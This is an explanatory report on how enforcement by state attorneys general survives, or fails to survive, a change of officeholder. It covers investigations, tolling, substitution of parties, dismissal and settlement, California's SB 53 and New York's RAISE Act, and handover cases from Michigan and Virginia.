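# Continuity of enforcement when a state attorney-general office changes hands

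## What passes to a new attorney general

Every American state has an attorney general (AG), who is its chief legal officer. The AG advises state agencies, defends the state when someone sues it, and decides which civil cases the state brings against businesses, for instance over deceptive advertising or price-fixing. The National Association of Attorneys General, a nonpartisan forum for AGs, lists control of the state's litigation and the authority to investigate among an AG's main functions. AGs act for the state and its residents as a whole and do not represent individuals, so the office does not become the lawyer of a person who files a complaint.

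AGs largely decide for themselves how to use these powers. NPR's *New wave of Democratic attorneys general may reshape the justice system* describes "sweeping discretion" over which legal challenges to bring or drop, and that discretion belongs to whoever holds the office. At a handover, when a successor replaces the outgoing AG, every open matter therefore passes to someone who did not choose it. What happens to each matter then depends a good deal on how far it has progressed. These powers now extend to AI safety. California has relied on its AG since January 2026 to enforce safety duties on the companies that build the most powerful AI models, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027.

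### How attorneys general arrive and leave

Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states. The governor appoints the attorney general in Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming, the legislature chooses one by secret ballot in Maine, and the state supreme court selects one in Tennessee. According to Ballotpedia's *Attorney General office comparison*, the term is four years in most states, two in Maine and Vermont, and eight in Tennessee, and 26 states set no formal limit on the number of terms.

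An attorney general is hard to remove once in office. According to James Tierney's *An Overview of the Office of State Attorney General* (2024), only the governors of Alaska and Wyoming can fire their attorneys general. Tierney was Maine's attorney general for ten years and has since advised AG offices of both parties in more than half the states. In other states, a governor who dislikes a lawsuit cannot end it by replacing the attorney general who brought it.

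Attorneys general (AGs) do leave early, often for a better job. Elected AGs are more likely than appointed ones to run for higher office afterwards, according to *Does Method Matter?* (2025), an article in the Albany Government Law Review. Three sitting AGs won governorships in November 2024. Ballotpedia's *How vacancies are filled in state executive offices* lists several methods of replacement, including appointment by the governor, the legislature or another official, and combinations of these. In Ohio, for example, the governor names a replacement under the constitutional provision *Governor to fill vacancies in key state offices*. The replacement serves until voters choose a successor at the first general election in an even-numbered year that falls more than forty days after the vacancy. A governor from a different party than the departing AG could thus change the party that holds the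 office without an election for AG.

Ballotpedia counts 21 irregular changes of attorney general between 2012 and 2024. This somewhat overstates the number of real handovers, because two of the four changes in 2023 came from a single episode in Texas. Ken Paxton left office that May, two stand-ins followed, and Paxton was back by September.

Most handovers keep the office in the same party. Ten states elected an AG in November 2024 and six chose a newcomer, but only Pennsylvania switched parties, according to a law-firm note on Mondaq. The mid-term replacements of 2025 in Missouri, Wyoming and Alaska each replaced one Republican with another, according to Crowell & Moring's *Key Takeaways To The State Attorneys General* (2025), while Virginia's voters replaced a Republican with a Democrat. January 2027 will be unusual. Legal 500's *2026 State AG Election Results* (2026) counts thirteen new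 AGs and five changes of party.

### Who stays when the officer goes

The AG has a small political staff and, below it, a large permanent one. Tierney lists six senior posts that nearly every office has, though the titles vary: a chief deputy, a chief of staff, a solicitor general (who runs appeals), and deputies for civil, criminal and public protection work. The chief deputy is always politically aligned with the AG, and the chief of staff may come straight from the campaign. All six advise the AG, who makes the final decision alone.

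Most of the lawyers who do the daily work stay when a new attorney general takes office. According to Tierney, most assistant AGs across the country serve "at the pleasure" of the AG, with no legal job protection, but they last through many AGs of both parties because each new AG keeps them on. He bases this on long experience and gives no retention figures. The roughly 1,300 lawyers in California's office do have civil service status. *State Attorneys General Lead the Charge Against President Donald Trump* (2017), a press article, described the vast majority of AG staff as civil servants, which suggests more legal protection than Tierney describes.

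Two recent leadership teams fit his account. Mondaq's *New Leadership In New Jersey* (2026) reports that when Jennifer Davenport took over in New Jersey in January 2026, she brought in a new first assistant and a new chief counsel, kept the solicitor general, and moved the outgoing chief counsel to another senior post. West Virginia Record's *McCuskey takes over as state AG, announces leadership team* reports that John McCuskey kept his predecessor's solicitor general and general counsel in 2025. Both successors belonged to their predecessor's party, so neither case tests his account very well.

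Lawyers who defend companies pay close attention to the senior posts. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke writes in *12 Days of Regulatory Insights* that a change of senior staff can materially affect an investigation even when the party stays the same. Foley & Lardner, another law firm, tells businesses to treat the choice of deputies and bureau chiefs as an early sign of whether priorities will continue. Tierney himself has sometimes expected less change. When New York's AG, Eric Schneiderman, resigned in May 2018, Tierney predicted "No change — zero" (Goldmacher and Feuer, 2018, *Eric Schneiderman Set Himself Up as Trump's Foil. What Happens Now?*). He made that forecast on the first day, and Schneiderman's own solicitor general then took over.

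Cases against companies come from the part of the office where the AG's own preferences count most. The civil division defends state agencies, which need lawyers when they are sued, whoever won the election. The public protection division, which handles consumer and antitrust enforcement, has no agency clients. Tierney calls its work the most apt to reflect an AG's personal philosophy of government, and according to Open Casebook's *Generic State Attorney General's Office Organization Chart*, the division's size directly reflects how committed the AG is to it. However, settlements now partly fund these divisions, and nearly all of them bring in more than they cost, so a successor who closes the big cases may reduce the office's income.

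### Before a suit exists

In a hypothetical case, a firm sells home cameras and advertises that the footage never leaves the house, but it uploads all of it. Buyers start writing to the attorney general.

If the handover comes before the office has opened an investigation, the new AG inherits only the complaints. They stay on file, and the staff who read them probably still work there, but the new AG is not obliged to investigate, and courts generally do not order an AG to bring a discretionary civil case. The office can drop the matter without producing any document that outsiders would see.

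An investigative subpoena, which some states call a civil investigative demand (CID), orders a firm to hand over documents or testimony before any suit is filed. State statutes generally let an attorney general issue one without asking a judge first. A subpoena sent under the previous attorney general remains in force after the handover because it comes from the office. The successor can withdraw it, narrow it or repeatedly extend the deadline, and a firm that stalls has little to fear unless the office is willing to go to court. A judge becomes involved only if the firm asks a court to set the subpoena aside or the office asks a court to enforce it.

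Defence lawyers treat the transition as an opportunity for their clients. The Legal 500 note advises companies with open investigations, civil investigative demands or settlement talks to consider using the transition to seek a resolution or "reset the conversation" with the new leadership, since senior staff may leave with the outgoing attorney general.

An unfiled investigation is the weakest thing an AG can leave behind, partly because of this silence. Investigations are mostly confidential, no court has a file on them, and an AG who closes one usually owes nobody an explanation. The other weakness is the limitation period, the time after a violation within which the state must sue. An investigation does not ordinarily stop it. Say the camera firm's false advertisement ran on 1 March 2023 and the statute allows four years. The state must file by 1 March 2027. An AG who takes office in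 early January then has about eight weeks to read the file, form a view and draft a complaint, and can kill the claim for good by doing nothing until spring. (If the firm is still running the advertisement, each new violation generally starts its own clock, so the state loses the older claims first. Some states also exempt their own suits from some time limits.)

A tolling agreement gives the office more time. The company agrees to stop the limitation period from running, usually because the alternative is an immediate lawsuit. If the camera firm signed an agreement on 1 June 2026 that paused the period for a year, the nine months then remaining would start to run again on 1 June 2027, and the deadline would move to 1 March 2028. The office signs on the state's behalf, so the successor benefits from the agreement without doing anything. Extending it requires the company's signature, however,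 and a company that senses the office is losing interest may prefer to let it expire. A successor who wants to end the investigation can also let it expire, and neither decision needs a judge's approval.

### Once the state has sued

Once filed, a lawsuit no longer depends on the attorney general who started it. In most cases against companies, the plaintiff is the state, or in California "the People", and the attorney general appears as its lawyer. When the office changes hands, the plaintiff stays the same and the new attorney general's name goes on the next document.

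Where the AG is formally a party, Rule 25(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure gives the same result. A case does not abate (lapse) because an officer who is suing or being sued on behalf of the office dies, steps down or reaches the end of a term. The successor automatically becomes the party, even if the judge issues no order recording the change.

An older, stricter version of the rule, quoted in a court opinion on FindLaw, let a successor continue a case only after showing the court, within six months, a substantial need to do so. In a note reproduced on Crushendo's study page *Rule 25*, the drafting committee concluded that the old system had "operated harshly in many instances". The 1961 amendment removed the requirements to apply to the court and show need. According to the note, "public officer" includes state and local officers.

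Local and state courts have rules that closely follow the federal one. The D.C. Superior Court's *Rule 25. Substitution of Parties* uses the federal wording. For cases on appeal, Nevada's *Rule 43* and Texas's *Rule 7.2. Public Officers* automatically make an officeholder's successor a party.

So the camera case stays on the court's calendar after the handover, with the same judge and deadlines, and the limitation period no longer threatens its claims. But the successor takes over all of the plaintiff's powers, including the power to drop the case. Jay Jones became Virginia's attorney general on 17 January 2026 and on his first day announced a 30-day review of all existing litigation to decide which suits the state should join or leave. He also immediately withdrew his predecessor's position in a voting-rights case about Virginia Beach. Both steps appear in the Virginia Attorney General's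 Office's release, *Attorney General Jones Announces Day One Actions to Keep Virginians Safe* (2026). WTVR's *Virginia AG Jay Jones launches sweeping legal actions on first day* (2026) described a sharp shift in legal strategy. Most of the cases named in the release are disputes over public policy or with the federal government, but an attorney general has the same power in a suit against a company.

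How much say a judge has over a dismissal depends on the timing and the court. In federal court, Rule 41(a) lets the state drop a case by notice until the company files an answer or a motion for summary judgment (a request to decide the case without a trial). After that, the state needs either a court order or the signature of every party that has appeared. Defendants seldom refuse to sign, since they usually want the case dropped. California's own courts give plaintiffs more freedom, because section 581 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure lets them dismiss at any time before trial actually begins, by written request to the clerk. When a judge does have to approve a dismissal, the judge usually considers whether it is fair to the defendant and gives little weight to whether a trial would have served the public better.

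A dismissal without prejudice leaves the state free to file again, but a later attorney general often can't rely on that. In federal court, the limitation period ordinarily runs as if the state had never sued, so a claim that was timely in 2026 may be time-barred when someone wants to refile it. Some states give a plaintiff a short extra period to refile. A dismissal with prejudice ends the claim outright.

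Settlement terms don't bind either side until they are signed. If the outgoing AG and the camera firm agreed on a figure in December but signed nothing, the new AG can ask for more, accept less or walk away, and the firm can also reopen the figure or withdraw. Once signed, the settlement is a contract with the state, and neither side can freely change it. In a consent judgment, the parties write the terms and a judge enters them as a court order, which still binds the company after the AG who negotiated it has left office.

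A judgment, whether it comes from a trial or by consent, is the most durable thing a predecessor can leave, because the successor cannot change or cancel it without a court. The court will normally want a reason, such as a real change in circumstances. But if the order requires the camera firm to keep footage on the device and the firm quietly stops, the judge will generally find out only if the AG's office reports it. A successor who could never get a court to lift the order can still weaken it by not checking whether the firm complies.

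The risk to a case on appeal depends on who won at trial. If the state lost, the new attorney general may have very little time to decide whether to appeal, usually 30 days from judgment in a federal civil case of this kind, and the loss becomes permanent if the state misses that deadline. If the state won and the firm appealed, the new attorney general can defend the judgment weakly or settle for less. The two sides can easily end the appeal by agreement, but only a court can vacate the trial judgment.

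### The two AI laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) both depend on this machinery. SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, and puts its heaviest duties on large developers. They must write and follow protocols against catastrophic risk, publish transparency reports and report regularly to the state, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). An analysis for the California Assembly describes a lighter transparency report for developers with less than $500 million in revenue. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) gives its aim as greater transparency and says collective safety depends in part on developers taking due care. Under the California Business and Professions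 Code's *§ 22757.15*, a suit for penalties can be "brought only by the Attorney General". New York rewrote its act in 2026 to resemble California's, with the same $500 million line for large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires published safety frameworks. According to Davis Polk, the AG enforces some of the act's duties, and a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services administers the act and enforces others. Both states elect their AGs, and both incumbents, Rob Bonta and Letitia James, won re-election in November 2026, according to *'If you run, we'll chase'* by Schatz, Barnes and colleagues. Unless one leaves early, neither office changes hands before January 2031.

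## Three views on whether enforcement survives the officer

California and New York will each eventually get a new attorney general, who may care more, less or not at all about enforcing the state's AI laws. Lawyers and scholars disagree about how much of an office's work survives such a change. One view, which might be called the officer view, is that enforcement lasts as long as the officer's interest in it. The office view is that the permanent staff and the continuing client keep a case going through the handover. The mandate view is that enforcement should change with the officer, because voters elect an attorney general partly to decide what the state enforces.

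The officer and office views are predictions, so evidence can count against them. The mandate view is mainly a judgment about legitimacy and is consistent with either prediction. Few people in this debate hold strictly to one view. James Tierney, the former Maine attorney general, gives good arguments for both predictions.

### Enforcement lasts as long as the officer's interest

*State Public-Law Litigation in an Age of Polarization*, a 2018 article by the Duke law professors Lemos and Young, observes that the level of enforcement can have "profound consequences for what the law means in practice", even when the wording of the law is perfectly clear. The reason is deterrence. Suppose the hypothetical camera firm discussed earlier earns $2 million by secretly uploading the footage, and a successful suit would cost it $10 million. If the firm sees a 30% chance of such a suit, its expected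 loss is $3 million and it does better to obey the law. If a new AG's lack of interest cuts that chance to 5%, the expected loss falls to $500,000 and breaking the law pays, even though the legislature has not changed the statute.

One person can make that much difference because most courts let the AG control the state's litigation. Marshall (2006) surveyed the court decisions on who controls it in *Break Up the Presidency?*. In *Ex parte Weaver* (1990), Alabama's Supreme Court held that the AG may "make any disposition of the state's litigation that he deems for its best interest", and that he could drop a proceeding over a state agency's objection. Some states give the governor more control. Oklahoma's Supreme Court ruled in 1908 that the AG needed the governor's permission to bring a nuisance suit against an oil company, and in a few states the governor can order the AG to prosecute.

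Defence lawyers plan for enforcement to change with the attorney general. The Legal 500 note of 30 November 2026 bases its advice about the transition window on the claim that new AGs can reset an office's priorities, staffing and multistate alliances even when the party stays the same. Earlier in the election cycle, Foley & Lardner's *State Attorneys General Elections in 2026* advised businesses to monitor how candidates talked about AI, mergers and consumer protection. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) expected the results to "significantly influence legal and policy outcomes" across the country. Such advice would make little sense if an office behaved the same way whoever ran it. But it is evidence only of what defence lawyers believe, and the firms that publish it also sell help with the transition.

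Texas is a more telling example. Ken Paxton, a Republican, hands the office to a Democrat, Nathan Johnson, in January 2027, which Tierney told NPR is "a very significant loss" for Republican AGs. He said other offices have good conservative lawyers but lack the size and weight of the one in Texas. If Tierney is right that most staff lawyers outlast their AG, the majority of the Texas lawyers will still work there in February, but Republicans will no longer choose their work. The office mattered to Republicans mainly for suits against the federal government and other policy disputes, so the example is weaker evidence about cases against companies.

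Some defendants conclude that they can outlast an attorney general. Whether waiting pays depends on two numbers that a company has to guess. Suppose the outgoing AG offers to settle with the camera firm for $10 million. If the firm refuses, it spends $1 million on lawyers, and then the successor either drops the case or settles it for $12 million. With a probability *p* that the successor drops it, waiting costs the firm on average

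(1 − *p*) × $12 million + $1 million.

Waiting costs less than $10 million only if *p* exceeds 25%. The firm should hold out if *p* is 30%, when waiting costs $9.4 million, and sign if *p* is 10%, when waiting costs $11.8 million. The figures are invented, but they show that a defendant should wait only if priorities are fairly likely to change in its favour, not just likely to change.

The November 2026 results gave many defendants little reason to expect that. All five changes of party went from Republican to Democrat, and many of the Democratic winners had campaigned on price gouging and digital surveillance by companies. Legal 500 judges that most of the eight newcomers from the same party as their predecessors appear to signal continuity, and it warns companies of a heightened risk of multistate investigations. Crowell & Moring also expects more enforcement in 2027, including on AI.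 A year earlier, in *Corporate Compliance Remains Critical as State Enforcement Initiatives Gain Momentum*, Griswold, Ridgway and Hutchins had drawn a similar conclusion from the 2025 elections. These results are consistent with the officer view, but that view does not imply that defendants can wait, because the next officer may be keener to enforce than the last.

The officer view also supports an argument against exclusive enforcement, the rule that only the AG may sue under a statute. American law often lets private people enforce public rules, through class actions or suits by groups such as the Sierra Club. Lemos and Young point out that these private suits would remain if states could not bring their own enforcement suits. Exclusive enforcement removes them, so when an AG loses interest in such a statute, no consumer group or class-action lawyer can enforce it instead. Sean Farhang,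 whom they cite, attributes the American reliance on private enforcement partly to polarisation and divided government. Legislators who don't trust future officials have a reason to give the right to sue to people those officials do not control.

Lemos and Young are fairly sceptical of private suits as an alternative to AG enforcement. Hundreds of private tobacco suits failed because judges would not let the smokers sue as a class. The states, which do not need a judge's permission to represent their residents, then succeeded. An AG can also demand documents before filing suit, while private plaintiffs generally have to file and get past a motion to dismiss first. That would be a serious handicap where the company holds the evidence of a violation, as it often would with AI safety duties. A private right of action would protect a statute against an indifferent AG, but in at least some fields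 private suits would enforce it less well than a willing AG.

### The office carries the case

Those who expect enforcement to survive argue first that a handover doesn't change the AG's client. In a 1974 decision that Marshall quotes, Kentucky's highest court held that the AG's primary obligation is to "the body politic" and only after that to the state's officers and agencies. If the camera firm deceived the state's residents, they still have the same grievance after the inauguration. An AG who drops a sound claim out of indifference serves that client badly, just as a private lawyer would.

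The analogy is limited, though, because a private client can tell its lawyer to carry on or hire another one, while the state has no comparable way to instruct its AG. Most of the courts in Marshall's survey let the AG judge what the public interest requires, so in practice the AG makes the decisions of both lawyer and client. Staff lawyers can make a principled argument to a new AG that the client is still the same, but the new AG does not have to accept it.

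Habit may do more to sustain enforcement when a new AG takes over. Lemos and Young note that AGs typically defend state statutes in court, even when a legislature of the other party passed them and the AG dislikes them. Democratic AGs defend criminal convictions, and Republican AGs defend civil rights and environmental judgments. Lemos and Young see large areas of everyday work where partisanship makes little difference, though they don't claim that the parties handle that work identically. Most of their examples come from defensive work, where someone else has started the case or passed the law. An AG has far more choice in an enforcement suit against a company.

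The offices are also growing. Gibson Dunn's *The Rise of the State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that many AGs have bigger enforcement budgets and staffs than before, and that experienced lawyers are joining them when thousands have left federal agencies. The firm tells companies that the current enforcement model is "structurally distinct" from that of three years ago, and it finds both Democratic and Republican coalitions taking aggressive positions. *The Expanding Role of State AGs in Antitrust and Consumer Protection Enforcement* (Auld, Bershteyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that states are creating new enforcement units and challenging mergers independently of federal regulators. A standing unit with its own budget and specialists is harder to neglect than a single case, and it gives a new AG who wants early results cases that are ready to pursue.

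Some former officials share this view. Matthew Platkin was New Jersey's attorney general until January 2026; the outgoing governor had appointed him in February 2022, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *2025 State AG Election Day Update* (2025). Mondaq's *State Enforcement in a Changing Antitrust Landscape* reports his prediction, at a 2026 American Bar Association conference, that the overlap between technology and affordability would define enforcement priorities for years to come. He was referring to dominant online platforms and pricing algorithms. On his account, these subjects come from the economy and residents' complaints, so they outlast whoever holds the office. But a new AG can share Platkin's priorities and still prefer to bring her own cases rather than continue his. Legal 500 observes that new AGs often set the tone by creating units and reorganising enforcement divisions,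 which can include units their predecessors created.

The most specific forecast comes from Swain Wood, who worked under North Carolina's Democratic AG Josh Stein and now co-chairs the law firm WilmerHale's practice advising clients on state AGs. He told NPR that the Democratic gains of November 2026 were "actually likely to increase bipartisan coalitions, particularly on economic issues", citing the tobacco and opioid settlements in which AGs of both parties had cooperated. The political incentives make this plausible. Several of the new Democrats won in states that recently elected Republicans and will face hard re-election campaigns, so they may prefer popular cases with support from both parties. They will also face pressure against such cases from local businesses, including some major multinational corporations.

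Academic research lends some support to Wood's distinction between economic cases and the rest. By one measure, AGs are as ideologically divided as members of Congress. Lemos and Young studied AGs elected between 2000 and 2012 using scores from the political scientist Adam Bonica, who estimates politicians' ideology from the donors they share. Even the most conservative Democrats were more liberal than the most liberal Republicans. (One Louisiana AG seems to be an exception, but only because he switched parties and is counted in both.) But the political scientist Paul Nolette found that suits against corporations were largely bipartisan, while suits that tried to force or block federal regulation showed wide partisan splits.

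Colin Provost tried to isolate the effect of party by studying which AGs joined multistate consumer-protection suits, controlling for the harm to the state's residents, the number of consumer groups there, median income and citizens' ideology. The AG's own party did not significantly affect the probability of joining. The number of consumer groups did, and citizens' ideology mattered only in cases against Fortune 500 companies. If that finding carries over to handovers, a change of party should make less difference to a consumer case than newspaper coverage of red and blue AGs suggests, at least where the residents and the consumer groups stay the same.

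Provost's findings may not apply to successors. Provost measured who joined suits, and an AG who joins a case at the start faces a different decision from a successor who inherits one halfway through. Nolette himself offers a financial explanation for bipartisan settlements: once a company is going to pay a large group of states anyway, an AG who stays out mainly gives up a share of the money. Provost's studies also date from 2010 or earlier, and the office has become more partisan since. The Republican Attorneys General Association raised $470,000 in 2002 and $16 million in 2014. In 2017 it and its Democratic counterpart abandoned their informal agreement not to target each other's incumbents, then spent about $10 million combined on a single race.

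More recent evidence from technology cases still shows both parties taking part. Forty AGs wrote to Congress in May 2025 to oppose a proposal in the federal budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years (Kelley Drye, 2025). Law360's *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity, By The Numbers* reports that 38 AGs proposed final remedies after the government plaintiffs won an antitrust case against Google, and that 16 continued one against Apple. AI and young people's safety were on the programme when the AGs' national association met in December 2025, according to Kelley Drye's *NAAG’s Farewell “Capital Forum” 2025* (2025). On the Regulatory Oversight Podcast, the association's representative Brian Kane described the bipartisan leadership structure it has adopted and how it trains new members. A new AG from either party thus joins colleagues who already work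 on these subjects routinely.

Signing a letter requires very little of an office, however. Lemos and Young make the same point about court briefs, where an AG who is the twentieth to sign probably hasn't committed much of the office's time. An inherited case against a large AI developer would need experts, years of staff work and a willingness to lose in public.

### A change of course is what the election is for

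In describing the 2026 result to NPR, Sean Rankin, president of the Democratic Attorneys General Association, said, "Voters picked AGs who will stand up and fight for them." He listed rising costs, the Trump administration and "bad actors" among the things worth fighting. If he is right about what voters wanted, a successor who only worked through a predecessor's cases would be letting them down. A Republican who won by promising to stop suing the state's employers could make the same argument. On this view, continuity has no special merit, and a legislature that gives an elected officer a statute to enforce has accepted that enforcement will change with elections.

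Marshall's essay supplies much of the constitutional background. Marshall, a law professor at the University of North Carolina, examined how well the states manage with executive power divided among officers whom the governor does not control, and asked whether the federal government should make its own attorney general independent of the president. The states divided that power deliberately. Ohio's drafters did so in the state's first constitution, in 1802, because they remembered an autocratic territorial governor, and many later states had voters elect the AG for similar reasons. Marshall thinks the arrangement works because, although governors and AGs quarrel, sometimes in court, they have not reached the deadlock that critics predict.

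Marshall's argument about accountability comes closest to the mandate view. Someone who chooses a president based on taxes or abortion may also get legal positions she dislikes. If she could also vote for the officer who forms those legal positions, she could choose them separately. Marshall takes the underlying point from the legal scholar Peter Shane and applies it to a hypothetical independent federal attorney general. He adds that this officer would answer to voters for errors of judgment.

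Marshall also argues that the AG should usually prevail over the governor on legal judgments, and the governor over the AG on policy judgments. He finds suits against private companies hardest to classify. Whether a company broke the law is a legal question, but whether to spend the state's limited resources on proving it can be part of an economic programme. His example is a governor who promises a business-friendly climate while the AG keeps bringing consumer and antitrust cases against the state's industries. If the choice of targets is partly policy, it is hard to object in principle when voters change it.

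He would probably not endorse the mandate view in full. He values AGs outside the governor's control because they can act according to the rule of law "rather than in the pursuit of a particular political agenda". To keep a federal version of the office from becoming too political, he suggests nonpartisan elections, an election in a different year from the president's, and a ban on former AGs running for president or vice president. He writes about the relation between an AG and a governor, not about what an AG owes to a predecessor's cases. Still, his reasoning suggests that a successor may drop a case because the evidence is weak or because other cases deserve the money, since the office exists to exercise that judgment, but not because the defendant's friends paid for the campaign.

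Twelve years later, in a more partisan climate, Lemos and Young reached a similarly favourable but more worried conclusion. An elected AG answers to the state's residents more directly than the leaders of a private group such as the Sierra Club answer to its members, and must also weigh crime, consumer and environmental concerns together. But AG elections are winner-take-all, and people who voted for the loser are still the AG's clients and constituents. They find it "deeply problematic" for a lawyer who claims to act for all of a state's citizens to ignore what a large portion of them want. By the same reasoning, a new AG who drops every case that the previous AG's supporters cared about has a representation problem, even after a clear election victory. Lemos and Young also warn that courts and other politicians may cut back AGs' powers if state litigation is bitterly partisan or merely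 looks it.

It is also unclear what voters decided. Adam Piper, who runs the Republican Attorneys General Association, told NPR that his candidates' policies remained broadly popular but were overshadowed by the unpopularity of the rest of the party. He has an obvious interest in saying so, though some of his candidates did run ahead of the Republicans standing for governor and the Senate in the same states. If he is even partly right, some offices changed hands for reasons unrelated to consumer or technology cases. Winners who campaigned on pricing and antitrust can reasonably claim support for more enforcement there, but not that voters wanted a particular investigation closed, because voters did not know it existed. Most investigations are confidential, and Marshall himself writes that accountability requires transparency.

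In some states the AG faces little competition in the general election. Massachusetts has had no Republican AG since Elliot Richardson left the post in 1969, as Lemos and Young point out, even though the state has often elected Republican governors. California and New York last had Republican AGs in the late 1990s. In these states, the choice between approaches to enforcement is made mainly in low-turnout Democratic primaries or outside elections. Rob Bonta, for example, first became California's AG in 2021 because the governor appointed him to a vacancy. A replacement appointed that way who changed the enforcement of SB 53 would have no mandate from voters until the next election.

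### The facts that would decide between them

Much of this disagreement is about what successors do with the cases they inherit. The officer view predicts that new AGs drop or neglect suits against companies as well as political cases, even when they belong to their predecessor's party. If the office view is right, the dropped cases should mostly be suits against the federal government and disputes over public policy, while consumer and antitrust suits continue. Any count based on court records will miss the investigations that a new AG quietly closes, and so make enforcement look more durable than it is.

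A successor can also keep a case but settle it for much less. In the camera firm's calculation, if the successor is certain to keep the case but will settle for $6 million instead of $12 million, waiting costs the firm $7 million including legal fees, and it should still refuse the $10 million offer. The size of settlements after a handover therefore matters as much as the number of dismissals. Settlement size is harder to interpret, because nobody can observe what the departing AG would have obtained, and a low figure may only mean that the evidence was weak.

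In multistate cases, other AGs may make up for one who loses interest. Lawyers from the firm Cozen O'Connor, writing for Bloomberg Law, describe the AGs' pooled investigations as "a de facto parallel regulatory body". Losing one member might have little effect on such a body, or it might depend on the two or three offices that supply most of the lawyers and experts. The research on who joins these suits does not show which is true. Each AG controls only their own state's claims, so the remaining AGs cannot recover penalties for a state that has left.

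If California's AG declines to enforce SB 53, an AI law, no other state's AG can sue under it. New York's AG could act against the same developer under the RAISE Act if the developer's conduct also violates that law, and shares enforcement of the act with the state's financial regulator. How much each statute relies on one elected officer therefore depends on which duties others can enforce and whether older consumer-protection laws cover the same conduct.

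## Cases that successors dropped or reversed

Reports of actual handovers tend to support the office view that suits against companies for breaking the law survive better than political cases, meaning suits against the federal government or over a disputed public policy. Successors have withdrawn from several political cases at once, sometimes within a week of taking office. There are fewer reports of a successor dropping a suit against a company, and those suits were usually already in trouble.

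In the handovers listed here, however, every successor who left government cases came from the other party, and every successor known to have dropped a company case came from the predecessor's own party. That makes it hard to tell whether the type of case or the change of party made the difference.

| State and handover | From | To | Type of case | What the successor did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1 January 2019 | Bill Schuette (R) | Dana Nessel (D) | Government | Left four suits against federal environmental rules within about three weeks |
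| Virginia, 15 January 2022 | Mark Herring (D) | Jason Miyares (R) | Government | Withdrew or changed sides in five cases by early March |
| Virginia, 17 January 2026 | Jason Miyares (R) | Jay Jones (D) | Government | Withdrew the state's consent to losing a case, four days in |
| Louisiana, 14 January 2008 | Charles Foti (D) | Buddy Caldwell (D) | Company | Dropped a suit against Amgen after about twelve weeks |
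| Ohio, January 2009 | Marc Dann (D), then a stand-in | Richard Cordray (D) | Company | Dropped a suit against paint makers within weeks |
| California, January 2007 | Bill Lockyer (D) | Jerry Brown (D) | Company | Dropped an appeal against carmakers after about two and a half years |
| Mississippi, 9 January 2020 | Jim Hood (D) | Lynn Fitch (R) | Company | Unclear |

### Government cases in Michigan and Virginia

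Three weeks after taking office, Nessel announced that Michigan was leaving four suits against the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to the Michigan Attorney General's *Michigan Withdraws from Clean Air Act Cases* (2019), two of the suits challenged limits on greenhouse gases from existing and new power plants. The other two concerned mercury from power plants and methane from oil and gas operations. Nessel withdrew on policy grounds, saying that under her watch Michigan would not be a party to suits against "reasonable regulations" on climate change and toxic substances.

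Her office described the suits as "originally filed by her predecessor", which makes Schuette's role sound larger than it was. The case titles list West Virginia, North Dakota, a coal company and an oil industry association first, and the Associated Press (2019) reported that Schuette had made Michigan a participant along with other states. Several other states and corporations were still contesting the rules, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan withdraws from lawsuits over federal environmental rules* (2019), so the suits could continue without Michigan.

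By 6 February, Michigan had withdrawn from 26 federal cases since the start of the year, including those four, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Michigan Withdraws from Two More Federal Cases* (2019). In one of the two latest, Michigan had backed a foundation that wanted to keep its donors' names confidential. In the other, it had backed Florida in a voting-rights dispute. Nessel said the cases "simply do not reflect what Michigan stands for".

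The next day she moved to withdraw Michigan from a case that does not fit neatly into either category. ExxonMobil had gone to court to stop public officials from investigating what it had disclosed about climate change, and Michigan had supported the company. The Michigan Attorney General's *Michigan Withdraws from ExxonMobil Case* (2019) describes the investigation as one into possible consumer fraud. The case was a policy dispute for Michigan but a company case for the officials on the other side. A handover in one state can therefore slightly change the opposition that another state's investigation faces.

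Virginia has changed direction twice in four years. Under Herring, it joined other states in challenging the EPA's repeal of the federal Clean Power Plan, and they won in the court of appeals. The case then went to the US Supreme Court as *West Virginia v. EPA*. On 19 January 2022, four days after Miyares took office, his solicitor general wrote to the justices that "following the change in Administration" the state had reconsidered and now supported the other side in asking them to overturn the judgment (Virginia Attorney General, 2022).

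Miyares's legal reason, set out in the letter, was that the text of the Clean Air Act never authorised the plan. In public, he explained the decision by saying that "Virginia is no longer anti-coal." Both reasons may be sincere, but the case shows that an AG who gives only a legal reason for leaving a case may also have a political one.

Virginia Mercury's *From the ERA to abortion* (2022) reports that Miyares's office listed five such changes when asked for a complete account. In three of them, on abortion, handguns and public money for religious schooling, he withdrew Virginia from briefs Herring had signed supporting one side. His spokeswoman said a new AG has to make these decisions at the start, out of respect for the courts. Legal experts told the newspaper the changes were entirely symbolic. Saikrishna Prakash, a law professor at the University of Virginia, doubted that judges count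 how many AGs are on each side. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled for the side Miyares favoured in all three cases and in *West Virginia v. EPA*, but if Prakash is right, it would have done so without Virginia's changes of position.

Virginia had a bigger role in the fifth case, as lead plaintiff. Herring had sued in January 2020 to make the national archivist publish the Equal Rights Amendment as part of the US Constitution. On 18 February 2022 Miyares asked to leave the appeal. His solicitor general told the court that the trial judge had been right to rule against the states, as The Washington Times (2022) reported. Illinois and Nevada continued without Virginia, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Drops Out of Equal Rights Amendment Ratification Suit* (2022), and lost the appeal a year later.

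The January 2026 handover had more practical effect. A 2020 Virginia law lets undocumented immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition at public universities. On 29 December 2025, the US Justice Department sued to invalidate it. A day later Miyares, who had already lost the November election to Jones, joined the department in asking the court to strike down the law, according to WTOP's *Virginia’s new AG Jones fights DOJ on in-state tuition for immigrant students* (2026). No judge had entered the agreed judgment by the handover, so on 21 January Jones moved to withdraw the state's consent.

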